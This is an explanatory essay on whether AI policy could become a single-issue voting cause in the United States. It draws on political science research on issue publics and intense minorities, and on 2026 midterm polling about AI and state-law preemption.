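# Could AI Policy Become a Single-Issue Voting Cause, and What Would Follow for Safety Regulation?

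## What is a single-issue voter, and what is in dispute over AI?

A single-issue voter is someone who will vote against an otherwise preferred candidate because of that candidate's position on one issue. The standard American example is abortion. Gallup polls have asked registered voters whether they would "only vote for a candidate who shares your views on abortion", weigh the candidate's position as one of many important factors, or not see abortion as a major issue. The share who said a candidate had to share their views was 19 percent in 2014 and 27 percent in May 2022. It reached a record 32 percent in 2024, according to NewsNation's *Record 32% only voting for candidates who share abortion views*.

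AI is a much newer subject for voters. Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, described the November 2026 midterms, the congressional elections held halfway through a president's four-year term, as the first test of voter sentiment on the AI race. Democrats won control of Congress. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported that pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn their spending into victories. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to or coordinate with candidates. Parties win and lose for many reasons, so the results alone don't show whether AI has single-issue voters or could acquire them.

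Salience is how prominent an issue is in a voter's mind relative to other issues. Intensity is how strongly the voter holds a view, and it shows in what the voter will give up or do for it. After a week of headlines about chatbots, AI may be highly salient to someone who would do little or nothing about it. An issue public is the minority of citizens who care a great deal about a particular issue and follow it closely.

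A voter can have an opinion on an issue without ranking it high or changing a vote over it, and polling on AI already shows a gap between opinion and voting. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said after the midterms that AI came last, at one percent, among the issues that drove people's votes. Yet when his firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug makers, as Mills (2026) reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

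### Where the idea of issue publics comes from

Political scientists distrusted survey opinions taken on their own long before AI became a political issue. Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) reported on a panel of Americans who answered the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten expected if people had answered at random.

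Converse found that people's answers from four years earlier predicted their current answers as well as those from two years earlier did. If people had simply been changing their minds, the more recent answers should have predicted better, because opinions would have had less time to move. He concluded that the public consisted of a hard core whose opinion on the question never changed and a remainder whose answers were random. This model fitted the data almost perfectly on one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electric power. It fitted other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a small number of people who really had changed their views.

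As a rough calculation, suppose a share *s* of the public has a fixed opinion and everyone else answers by coin toss at each interview. The share of people who give the same answer twice is then *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. If that share is thirteen in twenty, *s* is 0.3, so about three in ten of the people who answered the poll have a settled opinion.

Bad questions could have produced the same noise, so Converse looked for respondents who had brought up a controversy on their own elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the standard questions were much steadier, nearly as steady as people's party loyalty, so the wording worked well enough for people who already cared. Converse argued that analysts describing opinion on a controversy should count only these people, its "issue public", because only they write letters to the editor or change their votes over it. None of the issue publics for the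 eight issues he examined included a clear majority of the electorate, and the smallest included less than 20 percent. Their membership also differed, so one person might follow policy on race while a neighbor cared about foreign aid.

Krosnick (1990), in *Government policy and citizen passion*, examined the personal importance that people attach to their policy views. Those who cared about a policy thought about it often, saw the candidates as far apart on it, based their presidential preferences on it and rarely changed their minds. He described a public made up of many small groups, each concerned with a particular policy, and found that most Americans belonged to very few. He traced membership to self-interest, social identity and values.

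Ryan and Ehlinger (2023), in *Issue Publics*, measured these groups in a new way and concluded that they exist but are smaller and more particular than scholars had assumed. Ryan and Ehlinger still think researchers have underrated the importance of issue opinions in elections, which could easily happen when surveys ask everyone about the same few broad topics. Vanhooren, Lucas and Breux, in *Municipal Issue Publics*, used a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people to identify 32 municipal issue publics in Canada, in areas from housing and policing to snow removal. About 45 percent of respondents could name a specific local issue they cared about deeply.

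"AI" may therefore cover several issue publics. Someone fighting a data center (a warehouse of computers that run AI and other online services) over electricity bills, an office worker afraid of losing a job, and someone who wants outside testing of the most capable models could all tell a pollster that they worry about AI. It is not obvious that any of them would change their vote over the others' concerns. Voters' worries may also be less specific than these. Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan in 2026, said at the event Mills covered that voters were not angry about any one specific thing happening with AI, but felt that the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control.

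### Does caring about an issue change votes?

The evidence is mixed for Krosnick's claim that people vote on the issues they care about. In *More Important, but for What Exactly?*, Leeper and Robison used American election surveys from 1980 to 2008 to test whether agreement with a candidate on an issue counted for more among people who rated that issue as personally important. They had 48 cases in which respondents had given both their position on an issue and its importance to them. Agreement clearly counted for more among those who rated the issue as important in 8 cases, where chance alone would produce two or three. In 12 cases it counted for less. On average, agreement moved the vote by about five percentage points more among people who gave the issue a high rating than among those who gave it a low one.

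Surveys of real elections make it hard to tell whether an issue drove a vote, because a voter who likes a candidate may adopt the candidate's position or assume without checking that the candidate agrees. To avoid this problem, Leeper and Robison ran an experiment in December 2016 in which 743 Americans chose between pairs of invented candidates with randomly assigned parties, backgrounds and positions on five issues. Participants had rated how important each issue was to them a week earlier. On immigration, a Pacific trade deal and emissions trading, the ratings made no difference to how much the issue counted in their choices. People who rated taxing the rich as more important seemed to give it more weight, and those who rated sending troops against ISIS as more important seemed to give it less, but neither difference was distinguishable from chance. Party mattered far more, as respondents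 were about 22 percentage points more likely to pick a candidate from their own party than one from the other party.

The study has acknowledged limits. The candidates were imaginary and there was no campaign. The issues came from a fixed list, so the people with the strongest commitments may have held them on issues that weren't included. This makes it harder to infer votes from polls about AI. Many people may call AI "very important" without voting on it, and even if AI ranks last, a few percent of respondents could still vote on nothing else.

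*The Limits of Partisan Loyalty* (Mummolo, Peterson and Westwood, 2019) estimates how much disagreement it takes for voters to abandon their party's candidate. Its experiments also used invented candidates, always one from each party, with randomly chosen positions. One study used polls to decide which issues counted as important, and the other used a preliminary trial to see which positions changed people's choices. The average voter was more likely than not to stay with their party's candidate until that candidate disagreed with them on four or more important issues. On issues that voters considered minor, such as trade policy or education standards, candidates could depart from their supporters' views while losing almost no support. A single-issue voter, then, is someone who would abandon their party's candidate over one disagreement rather than four.

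### What the two sides want

The restriction side includes people and groups who want the law to limit AI development, release or construction. Some want safety regulation, meaning legal duties on the developers of the most capable models, such as testing, disclosure, audits, incident reports or licensing. Others are mainly trying to stop a data center near their homes. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, list further grievances, including lost jobs, the political power of a few very large companies, and damage to journalism and education. They also observe that both progressives and Trump supporters have joined local opposition to data centers.

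The open-access side wants people to be able to build, publish and use AI with few legal limits. That includes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The Trump administration has made AI a central part of its plans for economic revival, and technology companies have lobbied against what they see as a patchwork of state rules. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* reported that the president's stated aim is a "minimally burdensome national policy framework".

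The dispute over AI does not divide neatly along party lines. Republicans and Democrats are about equally likely to be more worried than excited about AI, and Leading the Future, the best-funded super PAC on the open-access side, set out to oppose pro-regulation candidates from both parties. Before the midterms, observers disagreed about how prominent the issue would become. Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that he expected AI to be "background music" in 2026, feeding economic anxiety without dominating the campaign. Sanders and Schneier expected AI's political salience to grow along with the money going into it, and urged candidates of either party to take up the cause.

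The two sides disagree most directly over preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. Advocates of restriction have spent years working for state rules, and a single act in Washington could undo much of what they have won. The industry would rather fight once in Washington than in fifty states. Congress rejected an earlier moratorium on state AI laws almost unanimously. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold federal funds from them. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move toward preemption since then and maintains that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. The dispute was still going on at the end of November 2026, when Broadband Breakfast published *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

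It is easy to outline a compromise on AI policy but hard to get people to agree to one. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft House bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and in exchange states could not make or enforce laws aimed at the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

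### How to recognize an AI voting bloc

Americans usually vote for an office in two rounds. Voters choose each party's nominee in a primary, and the nominees then compete in the general election in November. Some states hold closed primaries, in which only registered party members may vote, and others hold open primaries, in which any voter may take part. Where one party dominates a district, the primary often decides who wins the seat.

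The most direct sign of an AI bloc would be voters who cross party lines in a general election, or switch candidates in a primary, because of AI. Switching in a primary is easier because the voter does not have to accept the other party's whole program. Abortion is an imperfect guide to how AI might affect votes. NewsNation quoted the pollsters as cautioning that candidates now mostly follow their party's line on abortion, so strong feelings are more likely to affect whether Democrats turn out than whom they choose. The parties are less clearly divided on AI, which leaves more room for voters to disagree with their own party. Nearly all the 2026 local ballot measures on data centers went against development, but they do not show that AI changed anyone's choice of candidate, because people could vote on the issue without giving up a candidate they liked.

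A bloc also needs an organization that can name its members and mobilize them. Most voters will not work out which candidate backs which version of preemption. Converse noted that in the 1960 presidential election, nearly the whole electorate learned unusually quickly that "the Democratic candidate is Catholic." He doubted that anything more complicated could have spread that fast. A group can simplify the choice in a similar way by grading candidates and telling its supporters whom to oppose, and parties can do this too. The political scientist John Zaller has described parties as organizers of issue publics, whose opinions leaders cannot easily shape. Daponte-Smith suggested watching for a single politician who makes AI a signature issue, as Trump did with trade.

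Political spending can give the appearance of a voting bloc where none exists. Leading the Future, whose funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, can buy advertising without having any members. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who had co-written a state AI bill. GZERO Media noted that the attacks might backfire because they let Bores present himself as the victim of a small group of AI oligarchs.

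Finally, politicians would have to act as if they feared these voters. They might change position on preemption, for instance, or refuse the industry's money. This is the hardest sign to detect, because a politician who changes position to avoid losing votes leaves little evidence in election returns. Mummolo and colleagues cite research on Dutch parties that changed their position on nuclear power around the 1986 election, which left voters no chance to punish them for it. If few voters defect over AI, that could likewise mean that candidates had already changed position. Some of the fear may also be largely unfounded. The political scientists Burden and Kim, reviewing research on congressional primaries, report that challenges from a more extreme rival are not particularly common and do not seem to push members toward more polarized positions. A legislator who gives way after a million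 dollars of hostile advertising may be afraid of more advertising, so the useful evidence is a change of position that follows pressure from constituents in a race where the industry has spent little.

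## How can a small group of voters outweigh a majority?

A small group can outweigh a majority when more of its members would change their vote over the issue. Most polls measure how many people support a rule, but politicians who want to stay in office also need to know how many voters on each side would switch because of it.

A small group of voters can outweigh a majority when more people in the small group than in the majority would abandon a politician over the issue. Suppose 100,000 people vote in a district, and 70 percent of them support a new safety rule for AI. If 1 percent of the supporters and 5 percent of the opponents would abandon a politician who voted against their side, the politician would lose 700 votes by opposing the rule and 1,500 by supporting it. Opposing the rule therefore saves 800 votes, even though most voters support it. If everyone who leaves votes for the rival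 candidate, the choice makes a difference of 1,600 votes to the gap between the two candidates.

A minority can make up for its smaller numbers if a larger share of its members will switch their votes over the issue. To match the majority, that share has to be a little over twice as large for a 30 percent minority and nine times as large for a 10 percent minority. But if 5 percent of the opponents in the example are ready to switch, the supporters pull ahead once slightly more than 2.1 percent of them are ready too, because each percentage point adds 700 votes on their side and 300 on the other. Most Americans tell pollsters they want AI regulated, so the restriction side may need only a fairly small number of committed voters to change a politician's calculation.

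### What enlarges the effect and what cancels it

The example assumes that every switcher would otherwise have voted for the politician, knows about the vote and has someone else to support. Even then, 800 votes matter only in some elections. Suppose the politician would otherwise win by 51,000 to 49,000. Voting against the rule would narrow the win to 50,300 to 49,700, while voting for it would lead to a loss by 49,500 to 50,500. A colleague who would otherwise win by 60,000 to 40,000 would keep the seat either way.

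Low turnout makes the same group count for more. Suppose that 20,000 people vote in the politician's party primary, including 1,000 of the 1,500 opponents who would switch and 175 of the 700 supporters. Opposing the rule is now worth a net 825 votes, about as many as in the general election, but 4 percent of the primary vote instead of 0.8 percent of the general election vote. Single-issue voters are also more likely than others to turn out, according to work by Berry and Gersen cited in *The Tyranny of the Single Minded*, a study of such voters and the US Senate by Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2019). However, Burden and Kim found that primary challenges from a more extreme rival are not particularly common, so the danger to the politician is easy to exaggerate.

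Voters also have to know what the politician did. *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action* (Hill 2022) quotes a member of Congress who told the political scientist Richard Fenno in the 1970s, "There isn't one voter in 20,000 who knows my voting record." The member made an exception for votes that affected the voter directly. *The Scientific Study of Constituency Representation* quotes another member from the same research, who said of constituents, "Most of what they know is what I tell them."

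If a lobbying group alerts all 1,500 opponents but only half of the 700 supporters hear about the vote, the politician could lose 1,500 votes by supporting the measure and 350 by opposing it. If all the supporters hear but only half the opponents do, the losses are 750 and 700, and the minority's advantage almost disappears. Voters can easily hold a legislator responsible for a recorded vote on a single-subject bill. This is much harder with a clause in a thousand-page budget or a bill that dies in committee, and a provision to override state AI laws could take either form.

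An equally intense group on the other side cancels the effect. If 1,500 people on each side would switch their votes over the issue, the politician loses 1,500 votes either way and might as well follow conscience or the party.

Small groups can also pool their votes. Drutman, in *The Paradoxical Reason Republicans Win Elections Despite Unpopular Policies*, describes a paradox worked out by Rae and Daudt, in which a Red Party and a Black Party disagree on three issues. Forty percent of voters agree with Red on everything. The rest form three equal groups. Each group agrees with Black on only one issue, different for each group, and votes on that issue alone. On every issue 80 percent of voters side with Red, yet Black wins the election with 60 percent. A small number of people who vote only on AI could have influence in this way, provided a party adopts their cause and its other supporters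 don't mind.

### Why the few organize more easily than the many

Political theorists disagree about whether an intense minority ought to get its way. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Robert Dahl considered a case in which a bare majority slightly prefers one policy and a large minority strongly prefers another. He doubted that anyone would want majority rule to settle every such case, but he also doubted that constitutional design could solve the problem. Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of graduate students' notes, reports that he rejected both judicial review and the equal representation of states in the Senate as solutions, neither of which identifies the people who care most.

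Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory*, imagined two couples deciding how to spend an evening. Three of the four people don't much care, while the fourth is tired and badly wants to stay in and talk. Letting him have his way seems fair and is likely to keep the peace, but Kendall and Carey denied that strong wishes should prevail merely because they are strong. They also doubted that polls asking whether people agree "strongly" or "mildly" measure intensity in a way useful to a political system. Much AI polling is open to the same doubt, because respondents give up nothing by saying they strongly agree.

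People can switch votes without joining an organization, but someone usually has to tell them whom to vote against. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why large groups with a common interest often fail to organize. Everyone enjoys the benefit whether or not they helped win it, and one person's contribution makes almost no difference, so each member does better by leaving the work to others. This is much less of a problem for a few companies that each stand to gain or lose a great deal. Olson thought large groups overcame the problem mainly by compelling people to join or by offering members something outsiders couldn't get.

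James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. A law requiring AI developers to test their models imposes costs on a handful of companies and spreads the benefit thinly across the public. Wilson called this "entrepreneurial politics", because people who each have little at stake usually need a skilled advocate to mobilize them, often with the help of a scandal or disaster. The neighbors of a proposed data center are a small group with a lot to lose, so on Olson's and Wilson's reasoning they should organize sooner than people who worry about what advanced models might do. Both theories still allow for a movement of people with that worry, and Wilson stressed that people also join causes out of conviction.

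### What senators do as elections approach

After a gunman killed twenty children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, polls found that about 90 percent of Americans wanted wider background checks on gun buyers. The following April, a measure to expand the checks failed in the Senate. President Obama said this happened because the 10 percent who opposed the checks stayed focused on the issue at election time. Senate procedure also contributed, since 54 senators voted for the measure but it needed 60 votes.

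Bouton and colleagues tested Obama's explanation more systematically. In their model, an incumbent votes on an issue once early in the term and once late, before seeking re-election. One minority cares intensely about passing regulation, another about stopping it, and everyone else decides on other grounds. The incumbent wants to win but also has a policy preference, which may simply be the party line. As in the switching arithmetic, the number of votes a minority can swing depends on its size and the strength of its feelings, but it also depends on how likely its members are to know what the incumbent did. Voters remember the late vote better, so it matters more for re-election.

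Suppose the incumbent disagrees with the stronger minority. If that minority is only slightly stronger than its rival, the incumbent ignores it throughout the term. If it is far stronger, the incumbent votes its way both early and late in the term. If its advantage is moderate, the incumbent follows their own preference early in the term and switches to the minority's side as the election nears. Incumbents who are retiring or have safe seats never switch because they have little to fear.

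Senators serve six-year terms, and a third of them face election every two years, so on any given vote only some are close to an election. Bouton and colleagues compared how these senators and the rest voted, using lists of important votes kept by Gun Owners of America, the League of Conservation Voters and the National Right to Life Committee. They expected Democrats near an election to move toward gun rights and Republicans near an election to move toward environmental protection, because each issue has a strong minority on only one side. They expected no movement on abortion, where the two minorities are about equally strong.

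| Issue and period | Individual votes studied | Gap between the parties | Change in the last two years of a term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns, 1994–2012 | 1,460 | 42 points | Democrats 7.0 to 8.5 points more likely to vote for gun rights |
| Environment, 1971–2012 | 37,277 | 38 points | Republicans 1.7 to 2.2 points more likely to vote for protection |
| Abortion, 1997–2012 | 4,995 | 72 points | No detectable change in either party |

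The results match the predictions, but the shift on guns is about a fifth of the normal gap between the parties, while the shift on the environment is closer to a twentieth. Bouton and colleagues also compared each senator with the same senator at other points in the term, in case Senate leaders schedule votes to suit whoever is up for re-election. In that comparison, the shift on guns rose to about 10 points and the shift on the environment fell to 1.3 or 1.4. Tom Harkin, an Iowa Democrat, voted on guns 11 times in the period. He sided with gun owners once, in 2008, on the only one of those votes held in the last two years of a term.

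The within-senator comparison also helps separate two explanations for why legislators vote as their constituents want, which is a problem in most studies of representation. Matsusaka (2024) distinguishes selection, in which voters choose candidates who already agree with them, from accountability, in which legislators adjust their votes to keep their seats. A state with many gun owners may elect senators who share their views on guns and would vote the same way without fear of losing office. Selection can't easily explain why the same senator votes differently shortly before an election.

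The evidence that reelection pressure causes these shifts is weaker. Democrats seeking another term moved 8 to 12 points toward gun rights and retiring Democrats showed no consistent shift, but the estimates for the retirees are very imprecise. Bouton and colleagues counted a seat as safe if its previous winning margin was in the largest tenth, and found no statistically significant shift among senators in those seats. On the environment, though, Republicans in safe seats still moved by about 1.6 points in one comparison, against 2.4 for other Republicans, so the evidence that a safe seat removes the pressure is thin.

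The size of the minority mattered roughly as the model implies. Bouton and colleagues used gun magazine subscriptions to estimate how many committed gun owners each state had. Democrats shifted only in states where that number was neither very low nor very high. The method can't detect gun owners' influence over a senator who gives way to them throughout a six-year term, so it may understate the power of single-issue voters where they are strongest.

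The votes studied end in 2012, and the pattern among Republicans may not have lasted. According to smotus, in *When Republicans stopped moderating to win*, senators of both parties now move right as an election approaches. That fits the earlier finding about Democrats and guns but casts doubt on whether Republicans still become more pro-environment before elections.

These three causes also had little money behind them. Lobbying spending on gun regulation was about 2 percent of that by finance and insurance companies, so Bouton and colleagues could reasonably attribute the effect to votes. In a similar study of AI, it would be much harder to tell whether politicians feared voters or the industry's advertising.

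### How candidates find out who cares

In Bouton and colleagues' model, politicians know how strongly each minority feels. In practice, candidates can't observe this directly, and voters have a reason to exaggerate if it helps them get their way. Hill argues that people who really care can prove it by giving up time or money, for example by volunteering, donating or attending a public meeting.

His model has three voters, two of whom form the majority. Each voter is either mild, valuing their preferred policy at 1, or intense, valuing it at some higher number. The two candidates want only to win as many votes as possible. They know which policy each voter prefers, but not who is intense. A candidate does best by siding with the lone minority voter if that voter cares more than the other two combined.

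In Hill's worked example, two voters form the majority and one the minority. Each has a one-in-four chance of being intense, and values the policy at 6 if intense and 1 if mild. Voters signal intensity by taking political action, which carries a burden of 0.5625 on the same scale. A minority voter who acts wins only if neither majority voter acts, and the chance of that is 0.75 times 0.75, which is also 0.5625. An intense minority voter can therefore expect a net gain of about 2.8 from acting (0.5625 times 6, less the burden). A mild one would expect to gain 0.5625, which only offsets the burden. Candidates can trust the signal because mild voters have nothing to gain by faking it. Overall, the minority gets its way about 14 percent of the time, although the candidates know all along that the majority disagrees.

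Hill also found an outcome in which only the minority ever acts. This can happen when fewer than about 30 percent of people care intensely, and it requires a more burdensome signal. Allowing such signals makes the majority worse off but raises the total benefit across all voters if intense voters value the policy more than five times as much as mild ones.

Hill developed the argument in the book *Frustrated Majorities* (2022). In a review with the same title, Goidel, Davis and Gåddie (2023) found the model well constructed but doubted that it described real politics. Candidates often misjudge what their constituents want, partly because they hear mostly from people who already agree with them. Pollsters can ask how much people care, so intensity may be easier to observe than position. Goidel and colleagues also asked whether an email should count for as much as a donation, and what to conclude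 about people who lack the means to send any signal. This last question matters for AI because an office worker afraid of losing a job may have less time and money for politics than an investor in AI companies.

Hill answered in *Response to Kirby Goidel, Nicholas T. Davis, and Keith Gaddie's Review* that the central result does not depend on voters' intensity being hidden. Even a candidate who knew exactly what everyone wanted and how much they cared would sometimes side with the minority. He conceded that he had not studied candidates who are unsure what voters want. He also emphasized that politicians stay with an apathetic majority when the minority is too small or not intense enough.

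### Do enough voters know, and does party matter more?

Brexit offered British voters an unusually good chance to punish legislators over one issue. The main parties were divided over leaving the European Union, newspapers and the BBC published the position of each Member of Parliament (MP), and an election followed within a year of the 2016 referendum. *Members of Parliament Are Minimally Accountable for Their Issue Stances* reports that people who disagreed with their MP about Brexit were only three percentage points less likely to vote for that MP. Where the share of constituents who agreed with the MP was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between constituencies), the MP's vote share was only 0.56 percentage points higher. The effects were about one and a half times as large when the main challenger took a different position, which gave voters an alternative. MPs surveyed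 for the study also expected the penalty to be small.

American results vary more. Nyhan and colleagues estimated that members of Congress lost about 8 percentage points of the vote by voting for the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. Rogers found that state legislators who were more in step with their districts gained less than one point. Because much AI legislation so far has come from the states, Rogers's finding may be the better guide for now. A shift of one point or less would decide only very close races.

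*Congressional Representation* (Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki, 2021) compared how representatives voted on 44 bills between 2006 and 2018 with how constituents believed they had voted and what constituents thought of them. Constituents rewarded agreement and punished disagreement. The effect on district results was much smaller, because a vote that angers some people in a mixed district pleases others. But a district-wide average can hide a small group whose members all take the same side and vote accordingly.

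Party loyalty poses a similar problem, since the average voter in Mummolo and colleagues' experiments put up with several disagreements before abandoning the party's candidate. In the Niskanen Center interview *Moderate Voters Matter*, the political scientist Anthony Fowler argues that voters who seem blindly partisan may simply prefer most of what their party stands for. If he is right, voters who stay loyal despite disagreeing with their party about AI do so because its other policies, taken together, matter more to them.

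Fowler's reply explains why people stay with their candidate, but it gives little reason to expect them to leave over AI. A better answer to both objections is that 95 percent of the opponents in the worked example also stay. Experiments on average voters reveal little about the other 5 percent, and the size of that group is hard to estimate. Ryan and Ehlinger found that issue publics are small, so if a third of the public reports strong feelings in a survey, probably less than a third is ready to switch.

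### How the voting system changes the result

An American politician who falls a few hundred votes short loses the whole seat. Under proportional representation, parties win seats roughly in proportion to their votes, so a party that loses 1.5 percent of the vote loses one or two seats in a legislature of a hundred. Goidel and colleagues expect that intense minorities would still defeat majorities under such a system, but less often.

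Single-member districts also give minorities an advantage, regardless of how strongly their members feel, because people who are a minority in the country can be a large majority in particular districts, and representatives then follow local opinion. One House member told Fenno that he or she believed in gun control but that the district was overwhelmingly against it, "so I decided a long time ago not to hassle that issue".

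In proportional systems, voters who care intensely about one issue can also win seats for a small party devoted to it, as long as the party clears any minimum share of the vote, which in Germany is generally 5 percent. The party may then be able to demand its policy as a condition of joining a governing coalition, so a few voters can outweigh many. American voters who care only about AI usually have to choose between two major-party candidates, and if the two agree about AI, switching votes can help their cause only in a primary.

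## How much do voters care about AI, and would they change a vote over it?

The share of Americans who said AI mattered in the 2026 midterms ranged from 1 percent to 35 percent, depending on how pollsters asked. The 1 percent named AI as the single most important issue, while the 35 percent counted it among several issues that mattered to their vote. Neither figure shows how many people would reject a candidate they otherwise liked over AI, so both can mislead politicians.

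### Why the figures run from 1 to 35 percent

AI does worst when people may pick only one issue. For its *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), the progressive polling group Navigator Research gave voters in closely contested House districts a list and asked for "the most important issue that Congress should make a top priority". One percent chose AI, and 2 percent chose it first or second. The results were similar in *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), a national poll for the news outlet Puck. Voters were asked to name the "biggest issue facing the country today" and then the second biggest, and 1 percent put AI first and 3 percent put it second. When Puck (2026) repeated the question in July, the figures were 2 percent and 2 percent, too small a change to mean anything.

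In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked half of its sample which one issue they would most like to hear their district's congressional candidates discuss. People answered in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Two percent mentioned technology or AI, 27 percent mentioned economic matters, and another 27 percent didn't know or didn't answer.

Many more people choose AI when a poll lets them mark as many issues as they like. In October, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, asked which issues were among the most important to people's vote. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 35 percent included AI, compared with 64 percent for the Iran war, 69 percent for health care and 85 percent for the economy. These figures may describe registered voters or some other group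 narrower than all adults, because EconoTimes' earlier *Poll Finds Economy and Cost of Living Tie as Top Midterm Issues* (2026) put the Iran war at 62 percent among all adults.

Rating scales also don't make respondents choose between issues. In the 2018 midterms, Gallup asked whether each issue would be "extremely important, very important, moderately important or not that important" to a person's vote for Congress. EconoTimes reported that in October 2026, 30 percent of registered voters gave Gallup's top rating to data-center construction and 47 percent gave it to the situation in Iran. Data-center construction is a narrower subject than AI, and rating it highly doesn't imply a view on safety testing.

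| Question format | Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one from a list | Navigator Research | May 5–14 | 1,500 likely voters in battleground districts | 1% | Cost of living 16% |
| Pick one from a list | Puck | June 11–14 | 1,012 likely voters | 1% | Cost of living 29% |
| Name one topic, no list | Pew Research Center | July 6–12 | 1,793 adults | 2% (with other technology) | Economic issues 27% |
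| Mark everything important | AP-NORC, from EconoTimes | October 8–12 | 1,119 adults | 35% | Economy 85% |
| Rate each issue | Gallup, from EconoTimes | October 1–19 | Registered voters | 30% (data-center construction, "extremely important") | Iran 47% |

The same voter can produce all of these results without contradicting herself. She might worry most about rent, then about a parent's medical bills, then about losing a job to AI. If she can pick only one issue, she picks the cost of living. She marks all three on a checklist, and she may call all three extremely important on a rating scale.

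Pew's questions show how large the effect can be for issues other than AI. In July, half of the sample got the open question and the other half chose from a short list. In October, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reported the share of registered voters who called various issues very important to their vote.

| Issue | Named without a list (July, adults) | Picked from a list (July, adults) | "Very important" (October, registered voters) |
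|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 27% | 47% | 84% |
| Health care | 4% | 19% | 68% |
| Immigration | 7% | 14% | 59% |
| Education | 1% | 5% | 62% |
| Foreign policy | 4% | 5% | 57% |

The samples differ slightly, but not nearly enough to explain the gap between 1 percent and 62 percent for education. This suggests that a majority could call AI very important to their vote even if almost nobody raised it unprompted. The July list also left AI out, and only 3 percent of people wrote in an answer that Pew grouped under "something else", so at most 3 percent could have named AI.

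An issue gets more support in a poll when it is listed as a choice and similar issues are not. In Navigator's previous poll, which covered a somewhat different set of districts, 23 percent of voters chose "threats to democracy" as their top issue. In May the pollsters added "integrity of elections" and "reining in government overreach" as separate choices. Threats to democracy fell to 12 percent, and the two new choices drew 5 and 6 percent. AI may lose support in the same way, because voters who object to it over lost jobs, corporate influence or electricity prices can choose jobs, corruption or the cost of living instead.

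Ratings also rise and fall with the news. In June 2022, weeks after a gunman attacked an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas, 55 percent of voters told Gallup (2022) that gun policy would be extremely important to their vote. By October, after Congress passed a gun law, the figure had dropped 17 points. An AI accident could raise AI's rating just as quickly, and even a modest federal law might lower it again. Ratings seem to depend on partisan mood too. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did in 2026. Democrats were more engaged that year, so a high rating for AI may partly reflect how strongly someone feels about politics in general.

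### What a low ranking leaves open

A ranking of 1 or 2 percent does not rule out an AI voting bloc, because abortion and guns can rank just as low. In Puck's June poll, 2 percent of voters named abortion as the first or second biggest issue, 2 percent named gun rights, and 4 percent named AI. Yet in a 2024 Gallup poll, 32 percent of registered voters said they would vote only for a candidate who shared their views on abortion.

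A voting bloc that could influence senators has barely shown up in this kind of poll before. In seven telephone surveys between 1998 and 2018, Pew asked registered voters which one issue they wanted candidates to discuss. Abortion never got more than 4 percent, and in August 2006 fewer than one voter in two hundred mentioned guns. That month fell in the middle of the period in which Bouton and colleagues found Democratic senators moving toward gun rights as their elections approached.

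Polls that ask voters for their top issue don't measure whether they would reject a candidate over a single issue. Someone can think the cost of living is the country's biggest problem and still refuse to vote for a candidate who supports gun control. If both candidates promise lower prices but disagree on gun control, guns can decide that person's vote.

A low ranking can mean that an issue has a small, committed following, as guns and abortion do, or that few people care about it. Drug abuse also got 1 percent as a first choice in Puck's poll, and it has no well-known bloc of voters.

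The polls also include too few people who chose AI to divide them by party or by what they want done. One percent of Navigator's sample is about 15 people, and 2 percent of Pew's half-sample is about 36. Some may favor a ban on more powerful systems, and others may want the government to leave developers alone. Their share is close to the 1.5 percent of voters who outweighed a majority in the earlier worked example, but they probably don't all want the same thing and probably wouldn't all switch votes for it. Figures this low are also close to the level at which careless clicking matters, particularly in online polls of volunteers.

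Concern about AI's environmental impacts has grown with no visible change in the share of people who rank AI as their top issue. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, reported that 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about these impacts, up from 41 percent a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of the rise. AI was the top issue for 1 percent of respondents in May, and its share was also 1 percent in Republican pollster Brent Buchanan's post-election figures on what drove people's votes. However, an issue can become much more important to voters before it overtakes the cost of living.

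Politicians' staff had noticed little demand either. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staffers, respondents picked the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in November. Six percent included AI or data centers, with almost no difference between Democrats and Republicans, while 93 percent included inflation and the cost of living. The staffers were about right about what voters would rank highest. But their answers are a poor guide to how many voters would punish a particular vote on AI, and an office that relies on them could miss a small group of such voters until they make themselves heard.

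### How many people want AI regulated?

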